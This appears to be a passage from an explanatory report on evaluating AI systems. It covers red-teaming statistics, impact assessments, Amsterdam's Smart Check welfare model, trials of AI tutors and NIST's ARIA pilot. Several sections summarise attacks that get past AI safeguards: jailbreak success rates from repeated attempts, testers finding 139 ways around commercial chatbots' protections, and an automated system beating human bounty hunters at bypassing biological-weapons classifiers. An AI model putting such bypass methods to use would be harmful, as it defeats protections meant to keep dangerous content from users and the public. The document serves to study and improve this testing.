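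*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of mismatch in a published study, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established rival. The new method got 392 tries at each request, while the rival was scored on a single answer. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time. The paper compares this to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

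They also tested repeated attempts without any special method. With 50 tries per request, the success rate reached 83% on a model that another study had rated among the safest. The best of the 17 specialised methods in that study had reached 88%. The two teams judged success differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the specialised methods' success may have come from repeated attempts.

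Giving every system the same number of tries only partly solves the problem. One chatbot might fail 1% of the time on every harmful request, while another always fails on one request in 100 and never on the rest. Attacks on either chatbot succeed 1% of the time on the first try. After 100 tries at each request, the success rate is 63% for the first chatbot and still 1% for the second. A single average doesn't show this difference, and the two faults need different repairs.

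When there are thousands of answers to check, another AI model usually judges whether each attack succeeded, and its errors can make one chatbot look considerably safer than another that is equally vulnerable. Suppose half the attacks on each of two chatbots succeed. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both chatbots.

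The requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in a published test set and found that only one clearly broke the company's policy, so a model that answered the other nine might have done nothing wrong.

They recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare like with like, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system. Feffer and colleagues would also have them report the instructions, because they consider a success rate uninterpretable without them. Few comparisons across separate exercises are likely to meet all these conditions. A red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible doesn't need a rate, since one reproducible example is enough.

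### Before and after release

Ahmad and colleagues compare the versions to which a developer might give testers access, from an unfinished model to a released product:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished model without safeguards | What the model might do with no protection, early enough to influence further training | It is harder to use and unlike the eventual product |
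| Unfinished model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should | Later protections may change the results |
| Unreleased system with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether filters and other outer protections work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the real service |
| Released system | How all the protections work together | Users already have access |

Testing before release lets a developer fix faults before they harm anyone. Red-teamers working on DALL-E found a group of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. Anthropic has described a longer series of steps for the classifiers that guard its models. Human testers attacked early versions, and the pre-release version went through further red-teaming that included a bug bounty, which is an offer to pay outsiders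 who find and report faults. A rapid-response process dealt with new weaknesses. Companies can offer bounties before a product is released, as in this case and the HackerOne challenge.

Some faults still turn up only after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on a computer. Its experts used that access to learn how the system was built, then red-teamed it after release. OpenAI reports that they found two new vulnerabilities, which in certain circumstances could have let a sophisticated attacker bypass its protections. Early access probably helped, since Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers were more effective when they had deeper access to the company's systems.

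Products also change after release, and a new model, an extra tool or a rewritten instruction can undo an earlier fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore advises against treating red-teaming as a single check before launch. Regulations such as the EU's AI Act now also give some developers a legal reason to do adversarial testing.

Aspen Digital's claim about timing is therefore half right. In these examples, red-teaming came after building, but several exercises took place before release, when the developer could still change or delay the product.

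### The public exercise of October 2024

Most people who red-team AI work for the companies that make it. In autumn 2024, the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence tried opening the work to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how the nonprofit recruited the testers. Any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifying round, part of a larger pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The 457 participants competed to make three language models break their rules.

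The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference on 24–26 October. Four companies had submitted products that used generative AI. Two teams of testers tried to make these products produce forbidden results in six categories from NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI. They also had to say whether the guide was useful for red-teaming.

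The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. The systems tested included Meta's Llama model and a video avatar generator from the company Synthesia. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to apply, a problem that a conventional benchmark built on those categories might never have revealed.

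The 139 figure is a count of methods, not a success rate. Without the number of attempts and the severity of each finding, it can't show which product was safest or how much danger users faced. It does show that a few dozen outsiders could quickly find many weaknesses in commercial products.

The full report might have answered some of those questions, but the government never released it. A participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a personal website. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. The companies had representatives at the exercise, so they may well have fixed their own products. Other developers could not check theirs for the same weaknesses, and the public could not find out whether any fixes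 had worked.

A similar exercise in Singapore was more useful. Humane Intelligence and a government agency there tested language models for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, and Kennedy and colleagues report that the results provided data for new benchmarks.

### Can machines replace the bounty hunters?

Human testers are slow, and a bug bounty may run for months before anyone finds an important weakness. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that would find ways past its classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It announced in October 2026 that it had met this goal.

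Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares the company's automated system with the best human submissions to bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison paired each of eight questions that the classifiers should have stopped a model from answering with each of three generations of classifiers. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

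This is a strong result, partly because both sides faced the same questions and classifiers, and Anthropic had published the goal beforehand. But the company designed and judged the comparison, and the announcement doesn't give the number or cost of either side's attempts. The published comparison covers only biological weapons, although the original goal also included chemical ones. Because the 24 pairs share eight questions and three related classifiers, they amount to fewer than 24 independent trials.

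The speed may matter more than the margin, because a developer can run a two-day test before every release, while a months-long bounty would be impractical. Human testers used to have to wait for a stable version, but an automated red team can attack each new version and check whether the latest fix works.

The experiment provides much less evidence about open searches, because the system was given the eight questions to pursue. Such a system might never have identified imitating a user's voice as a problem. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends automation for covering more risks but calls the human element crucial. Anthropic (2026) itself lists both bug bounties and red-teaming among the methods it uses to keep checking its protections.

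### Beyond the model

All the exercises so far tested something that already existed, and most focused on what a model would say or do. Majumdar and colleagues argue that this is too narrow. They say red-teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that it loses much of its value if it starts only when the product is ready. They want organisations to keep testing models but also to red-team the whole system, including the people and procedures around it, at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

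A red team for the health chatbot would ask at inception whether a telephone line staffed by nurses might work better. During design it might question the assumption that frightened parents will read a warning, and at the data stage it could look for groups of patients missing from the records. Later it would check whether anyone answers when the chatbot refers an emergency to a human, and what happens to patients' conversations when the company shuts the service down. The service could fail at any of these points even if the model passed every test of its answers.

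The criticism has some independent support. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use collections of red-teaming prompts. They found that the practitioners' ideas of risk tended to leave out the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. A list of single English prompts will miss dangers that appear only over a long conversation, or in another language or culture. Practitioners are aware of this problem, however. The first of Microsoft's lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it.

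Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not report a trial of it, so there is no evidence yet that their seven stages would catch more failures than spending the same money on testing models. They acknowledge that coordination would be difficult and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. A wider definition could also make the term less useful, because a company could call a meeting about its plans red-teaming without ever letting anyone attack the product.

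Their version would nevertheless let red-teaming begin before there is a working model whose answers can be attacked, because a team needs only the proposal to challenge the case for building a chatbot. Red-teaming at that stage would overlap with an impact assessment, since both would involve asking who might be worse off if the hospital replaced its nurses' telephone line.

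## Should effects on people and society be assessed before or after release?

The term "impact assessment" covers both forecasting a system's effects before release and measuring them afterwards, although forecasts and measurements are different kinds of evidence. Before a hospital replaces its nurses' telephone line with a health chatbot, it can only forecast the effects from the plan, test results and other hospitals' experience. Once the chatbot is in use, the hospital can measure what happened to the people who called.

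Impact assessment is older than modern AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects such as dams before approving them. Agencies must also consider alternatives, but need not choose the least harmful one. Privacy regulators adapted the idea in the 1990s, and since 2018 organisations in the EU have had to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Also in 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. Canada made them compulsory for its federal government in April 2019. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), users there have included the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

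A single assessment before approval suits AI less well than it suits construction, because a chatbot may get a new model every few months, while a dam is much the same ten years after it is completed.

### The steps of an assessment

There is no single official procedure, but most versions include something like these seven steps, shown here for the telephone line:

1. Purpose. The hospital writes down what the chatbot is for and what else might achieve the same thing, such as hiring more nurses.
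2. People affected. These include callers, but also the nurses, the emergency department that receives the callers, and people who cannot describe symptoms well in the chatbot's language.
3. Possible harms and benefits. Callers may wait less and may also get worse advice.
4. Likelihood and severity. The hospital estimates how often each harm would happen and how bad it would be.
5. Safeguards. It might pass every call about a baby to a nurse.
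6. Decision. A named person approves the plan, changes it, limits it to a trial or drops it.
7. Review. The hospital sets a date to compare the forecast with events.

The fourth step can be simple arithmetic. Say the line takes 200,000 calls a year, and 1% of them concern a newborn with a fever. If the chatbot fails to send 2% of those 2,000 babies to hospital, it makes 40 dangerous errors a year. Nurses who miss 1% would make 20. Before the launch, though, the hospital may know only that the chatbot's error rate is between 0.5% and 5%. It can then forecast only that the chatbot will make between 10 and 100 errors a year, which is anywhere from half as many as the nurses to five times as many.

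A year later, the hospital could count the errors only if it had arranged to follow up with the families, because records of the calls would show the advice given but not what happened to the babies. Even with a perfect count, the hospital would have to decide by judgement, not by formula, how many shorter waits would make up for one more missed infection.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are apparent, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The hospital, for example, might learn that the chatbot gives poor advice only after the nurses have found other jobs, with four years left on the software contract.

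Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, the hospital could keep half its nurses for the first year. This costs money and may look wasteful if the chatbot turns out well.

The dilemma is less severe for software because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, although the habits and institutions that have grown up around it are harder to change. A shadow test also helps, because a team can learn something about effects before anyone depends on the system. In this test, a model processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The hospital could run the chatbot on transcripts of nurses' calls and compare its advice with theirs. That would reveal bad advice, but not how callers would respond to good advice, which was a large part of the problem in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

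### What the rules require

Three sets of rules or guidance show how governments and standards bodies have dealt with the timing.

| | Who assesses | First assessment | Later assessments | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | At the start of design, then again before production | On a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change | Compulsory since April 2019 |
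| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of some credit and insurance systems | Before first use | When any element of the assessment goes out of date | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Guidance on how to choose the stage | Guidance for the whole lifecycle | Voluntary |

Both compulsory schemes require the first assessment before a system is used, and Canada's requires it before the system is built. Aspen Digital's statement that impact assessment comes after systems "have been built and deployed" therefore misdescribes these rules, though they also require later updates.

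Canada's version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, is a scored questionnaire. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. If the second group earns at least 80% of its points, the risk score falls by 15%. The risk score, as a percentage of 169, places the project at one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25%, little or no impact) to Level IV (above 75%, very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, for instance on outside review and human involvement in decisions.

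A project with 90 risk points would score 53%, which is Level III. If it earned 62 points for safeguards, its score would drop to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, but 61 points would earn no reduction. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 safeguard points, so a department could earn the reduction without earning any points for consultation.

The instructions also require officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, this gives an unknown risk the lowest score, which matters most in early assessments because officials know least at the start of design. The second assessment, which has to match the system as built, should correct some of these answers. The Secretariat accepts that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development, and it advises more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or operate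 in changing conditions. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, an update to the form linked to changes in the rules in June 2025 added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things the assessment must describe: the process in which the organisation will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must then send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

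Unlike the seven steps above, Article 27 does not ask for the expected benefits or for alternatives, and it sets no level of risk at which the organisation has to abandon the plan. An organisation may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's provider. This saves work, but the existing assessment may cover quite different people, such as welfare applicants in another city.

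The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment the European Union adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. A public authority whose system is already in use by then has until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before that.

The same amendment lets organisations refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment they have already done when they carry out their fundamental rights assessment. Two digital and civic rights groups reacted somewhat differently. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the fundamental rights assessment to data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* points out that ECNL itself had recommended cross-references, and that organisations must still assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a system. ECNL's greater fear had been that data protection assessments would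 replace the new ones altogether, and some companies had wanted to remove the requirement. Whether EDRi's worry is justified will depend largely on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to write.

ISO's standard is more flexible. It gives guidance on when to assess effects and how to fit the assessment into an organisation's existing risk management. The standard is voluntary, and a copy costs 181 Swiss francs.

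### Smart Check: a careful assessment and a failed pilot

Amsterdam did most of what these rules require, and more, with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and reported on it in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center republished the story as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

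Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, when a national scandal over a childcare benefits algorithm came to light. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and choose them better, since more than half of its investigations of applications found nothing wrong. It forecast that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

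The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's public entry for the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of its effects, including those on data protection and human rights. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the model.

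In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led staff to use fewer characteristics and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

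The city went ahead with what amounted to a shadow test. The model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its human caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found that they, unlike the model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

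Whether the model was unfair to a group depended partly on the definition. Lighthouse Reports, in its account of the methods behind the investigation, gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
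| Of those not worth investigating, the share it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Of those it flagged, the share it flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No amount of tuning can make all four measures equal if the groups really differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data did. Let *r* be that share, *f* the share of the other applicants whom a model flags wrongly, and *t* the share of the deserving cases it catches. The proportion of flags that are wrong is then

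*f*(1 − *r*) / (*f*(1 − *r*) + *tr*).

If *f* is 30% and *t* is 60% for everyone, the model's error rates are the same for both groups, but 36% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 25% of those on non-Dutch applicants. The value of *r* was also uncertain, because it came from past investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly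 flagged, and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women, in ways that would be hard to detect.

The city then used the model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

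The training data may explain the surplus of flags. More than half of its cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the score needed for a flag was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias if the model had wrongly flagged more than 10% of the men.

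In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, this was quite a good result, because Amsterdam learned about the effects while the system was small and easy to abandon. The forecasts had been wrong on the two points that mattered most, accuracy and fairness, even though the city had tested both on real applications. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, describes the model as "out of use" but still lists fairer treatment and better selection as its advantages.

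The council's forecast was more accurate. Without any data, its members had opposed the pilot partly because they feared discrimination. But they did not predict who would be discriminated against, and such a general warning could apply to almost any system, including the caseworkers the city went back to. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, in favour of a process with known biases.

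Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. The Smart Check case partly supports her. The shadow test revealed a serious bias before the model had affected any applicants, but only the pilot revealed the next one.

### Measuring an effect with a randomised trial

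Amsterdam had trouble determining how caseworkers would have handled the same applications. According to the June 2025 story, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the old process entirely during the pilot, making a direct comparison impossible. A comparison with earlier months is weaker because the applicants or the economy may have changed.

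A randomised trial solves this problem by including a comparison group studied over the same period. The effect of an AI tutor on one pupil is the difference between her score with the tutor and her score without it, and nobody can observe both. Researchers therefore randomly assign many pupils to work with or without the tutor. The two groups should then be alike on average in ability, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody recorded. If their scores later differ by more than chance would explain, the tutor is the likely cause.

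The estimated effect is the average score of the tutor group minus the average of the control group. Researchers often express it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. With *n* pupils in each group, the standard error in those units is

√(2/*n*).

With 800 pupils in each group, the standard error is 0.05, and the 95% interval extends about 0.1 either way. This assumes that pupils' results are independent. But researchers may have to assign whole classes when a teacher runs the lessons, and classmates tend to have similar results, partly because they share a teacher. With classes of 30 and a correlation of 0.2 between classmates, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, and the interval widens to about 0.26 either way. The trial would need 5,440 pupils in each group to bring this back to 0.1.

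Problems that arise after randomisation can still distort a trial's results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several that are typical of AI. People in the control group may use a chatbot on their own, and a company may update the model halfway through the study. If an AI tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, but 40% of the control group gets the same benefit from a free chatbot, the measured difference would be only 0.18. The paper recommends fixing the model version and checking which tools participants use. It also warns against applying results from one group of people, task or model to others.

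Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 show how much that last warning matters. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The gain was more than a year's typical progress.

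At an American university, access to an AI tutor had the opposite effect. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors and found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the third trial, in which pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools made small gains with Khan Academy, an online learning service, and its AI tutor. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering a tutor than about the effect of learning with one. If a tutor raised its users' scores by 0.3 standard deviations but only a fifth of pupils used it, the average gain across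 all pupils would be 0.06 standard deviations.

These results do not contradict each other, because the tutors, ages and subjects differed. An important part of the explanation may be that teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which makes it harder for pupils to ignore the tutor or have it do the work. This is a guess, and testing it would require a trial that varied only the teacher's involvement. Google has an interest in the Sierra Leone result, although randomisation leaves less room for favourable choices than most methods.

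Given the three trials, a school system deciding whether to buy a tutor would find it hard to defend a confident forecast of benefit or harm. An assessment before purchase could still identify what to look for. For example, the strongest students gained most in Sierra Leone, so a school should check whether a tutor widens the gap between its pupils even if the average rises. A trial can also take place before general release, since it needs only a working product and willing participants.

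When researchers cannot randomise, they have to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or the same people before and after they started using it. Such studies can be large and realistic, but early adopters may differ from other people in ways that also affect the outcomes being measured. In one of these studies, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

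Taken at face value, those figures mean up to 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or about twice as much activity per release as before. The extra code may have gone into larger or better products, or into work that nobody finished. Either way, a company that forecast its output from activity would have been far too optimistic. Randomisation would not have prevented that mistake, because even a perfectly run trial can measure the wrong outcome.

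### Who assesses what

Trials like these are rare, and most of what the public knows about a model's social effects comes from documents its developer publishes at release and from later studies by outsiders. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 248 sources from after release. Of those 248, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who tested both their own models and others'.

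The researchers scored each document on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A document got 0 if it reported nothing on a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' evaluations averaged 2.64.

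The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. The team found most of the outside studies by searching for each of the seven subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed ones from that search. A paper about bias in language models will naturally describe its tests of bias in detail, while a developer's report covers a whole model and got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a document reports a test, so a detailed report of a bad test could still get a 3.

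Outsiders do much of the thorough work on bias, unequal performance and sensitive content, which they can study by prompting a model. They can find out far less about costs and working conditions, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used, or how many people labelled its data and in which countries. Just 15 of the 186 developer reports (8%) had anything on labour, and third parties had published almost nothing on it either. Waiting until after release to assess subjects like these does not help unless the developer discloses the facts.

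Developers have shown they can report such effects. Meta's reports averaged 2.75 out of 3 on environmental costs, while Anthropic's and Mistral's averaged 0. The average across all developers fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined over the period, though it recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied. That quarter included 11 models, so it is too early to call the recovery a trend.

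Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies preferred to report nothing about the environment because it had become a touchy subject. A third said that bias was hard to evaluate because it depends so much on context. Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but the answers fit the pattern in the documents, where the most consistent attention went to sensitive content, which can embarrass a company quickly.

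The survey deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust, inequality or employment, so it doesn't cover effects on the hospital nurses' jobs. Developers can often assess its seven subjects without knowing the application, but most covered even those thinly.

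## What happens when the same system is tested in several ways?

Developers and outside researchers usually test different models at different times. When their results disagree, it is hard to tell whether the methods or the systems account for the difference. The obvious way to find out is to test one system with several methods, but few evaluators have done this.

NIST, the US measurement agency, is one of the few organisations to test the same system in several ways. In spring 2024 it launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), partly because the results of existing evaluations were difficult to generalise to the real world, according to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

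### Three scenarios and three kinds of test

All the applications were chatbots, and each had to handle at least one of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user has reached. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that suits a person's diet and allergies, and in Pathfinder, it gives travel advice.

The scenarios are harmless substitutes for more serious risks. The draft plan for the pilot, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), explains that spoilers stand in for dangerous information, for example about biological materials. Meal Planner represents the risk that AI serves some groups worse than others, and Pathfinder the risk that it confidently states falsehoods. These substitutes make testing safe and repeatable, but the results may not transfer,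 because developers train models at length to refuse questions about weapons and probably few have made a comparable effort to stop them revealing TV spoilers.

Each application went through three levels of testing:

| Level | Who or what tested the application | What happened | What NIST wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | A script of three to eight fixed prompts | The application answered the same prompts as others in its scenario | Does it work as claimed? |
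| Red-teaming | 51 people | They tried to make it break its rules | How many violations can testers produce, and under what conditions? |
| Field testing | 19 people | They used it for an ordinary purpose until they had what they needed | How often do users meet harmful or helpful content, and how do they perceive it? |

Model testing was in effect a very small benchmark. Schwartz and colleagues call it a confirmatory step because they assumed developers had already tested their models thoroughly. They treated the applications as equivalent to systems in final pre-deployment testing. Field testing in this form, like a randomised trial, can therefore come before deployment.

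The red-teamers could break an application's rules in two ways. With Meal Planner, they could get it to put a forbidden ingredient in a recipe or to withhold a recipe it should have provided. The instructions for Pathfinder used the example of driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers, by contrast, chose their own series, diet or trip.

Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. A higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable, which means it may not do what it is meant to do, or may not do it consistently.

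### A different worst score each time

NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Red-teaming gave the worst result for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers, and model testing for Meal Planner. Someone who had run only the fixed prompts would have found little wrong with Pathfinder, and someone who had run only the field test would have missed most of the apparent trouble with Meal Planner.

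The overall score is simply the worst of the three. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe the method, which they call a measurement tree because it combines individual answers into scores for each question, then for each group of people, then for each level of testing. The printed figures fit their description. In Meal Planner's model testing, annotators answered five questions, and the average of the five scores is

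(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30.

The red-teaming score is the average of the annotators' score (3.74) and the testers' own (3.05). The field-testing score is calculated the same way, except that the testers' score is the median of their questionnaire scores. The last step is to take the highest score across the three levels.

Taking the maximum makes sense for safety, because averaging can hide a serious fault that one method finds and the other two miss. An average across levels would have given Meal Planner 4.16. But the maximum also favours whichever score overestimates the risk most. If an application's true risk were 3 at every level, and each score had a standard error of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.85. Meal Planner's overall score comes entirely from the fixed prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores there come from small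 samples.

NIST's use of the median also affected which type of test gave the worst result. TV Spoilers' field testers produced scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0 on five questions, for a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean at this step, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score of 3.55. Red-teaming would then have given the worst result for two of the three applications.

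### Users and annotators

The levels also differ in what people were asked about. Annotators answered more questions about the conversations with human testers than about the scripted ones, and nobody filled in a questionnaire for the script. A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that annotators answered at every level. These cover whether the application worked as claimed, whether it addressed the request, whether it broke its rules, whether its information was out of date, and whether the user seemed dissatisfied. Averaging NIST's published scores for those five gives:

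| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Field testing is no longer the worst level for any application. TV Spoilers did worst there only because of what the users themselves reported.

Those users were more lukewarm than unhappy. When they rated how helpful, complete and satisfying the information was, the typical score was 5.00, which corresponds to the middle of the questionnaire's seven-point scale. They rated its accuracy highly, and the typical user strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed any spoilers. A plausible explanation is that the chatbot held back harmless details along with the spoilers, but the scores alone can't confirm this. A red-teamer trying to extract a plot twist might well have counted the same caution as a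 success for the application.

Meal Planner had the opposite pattern, and Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

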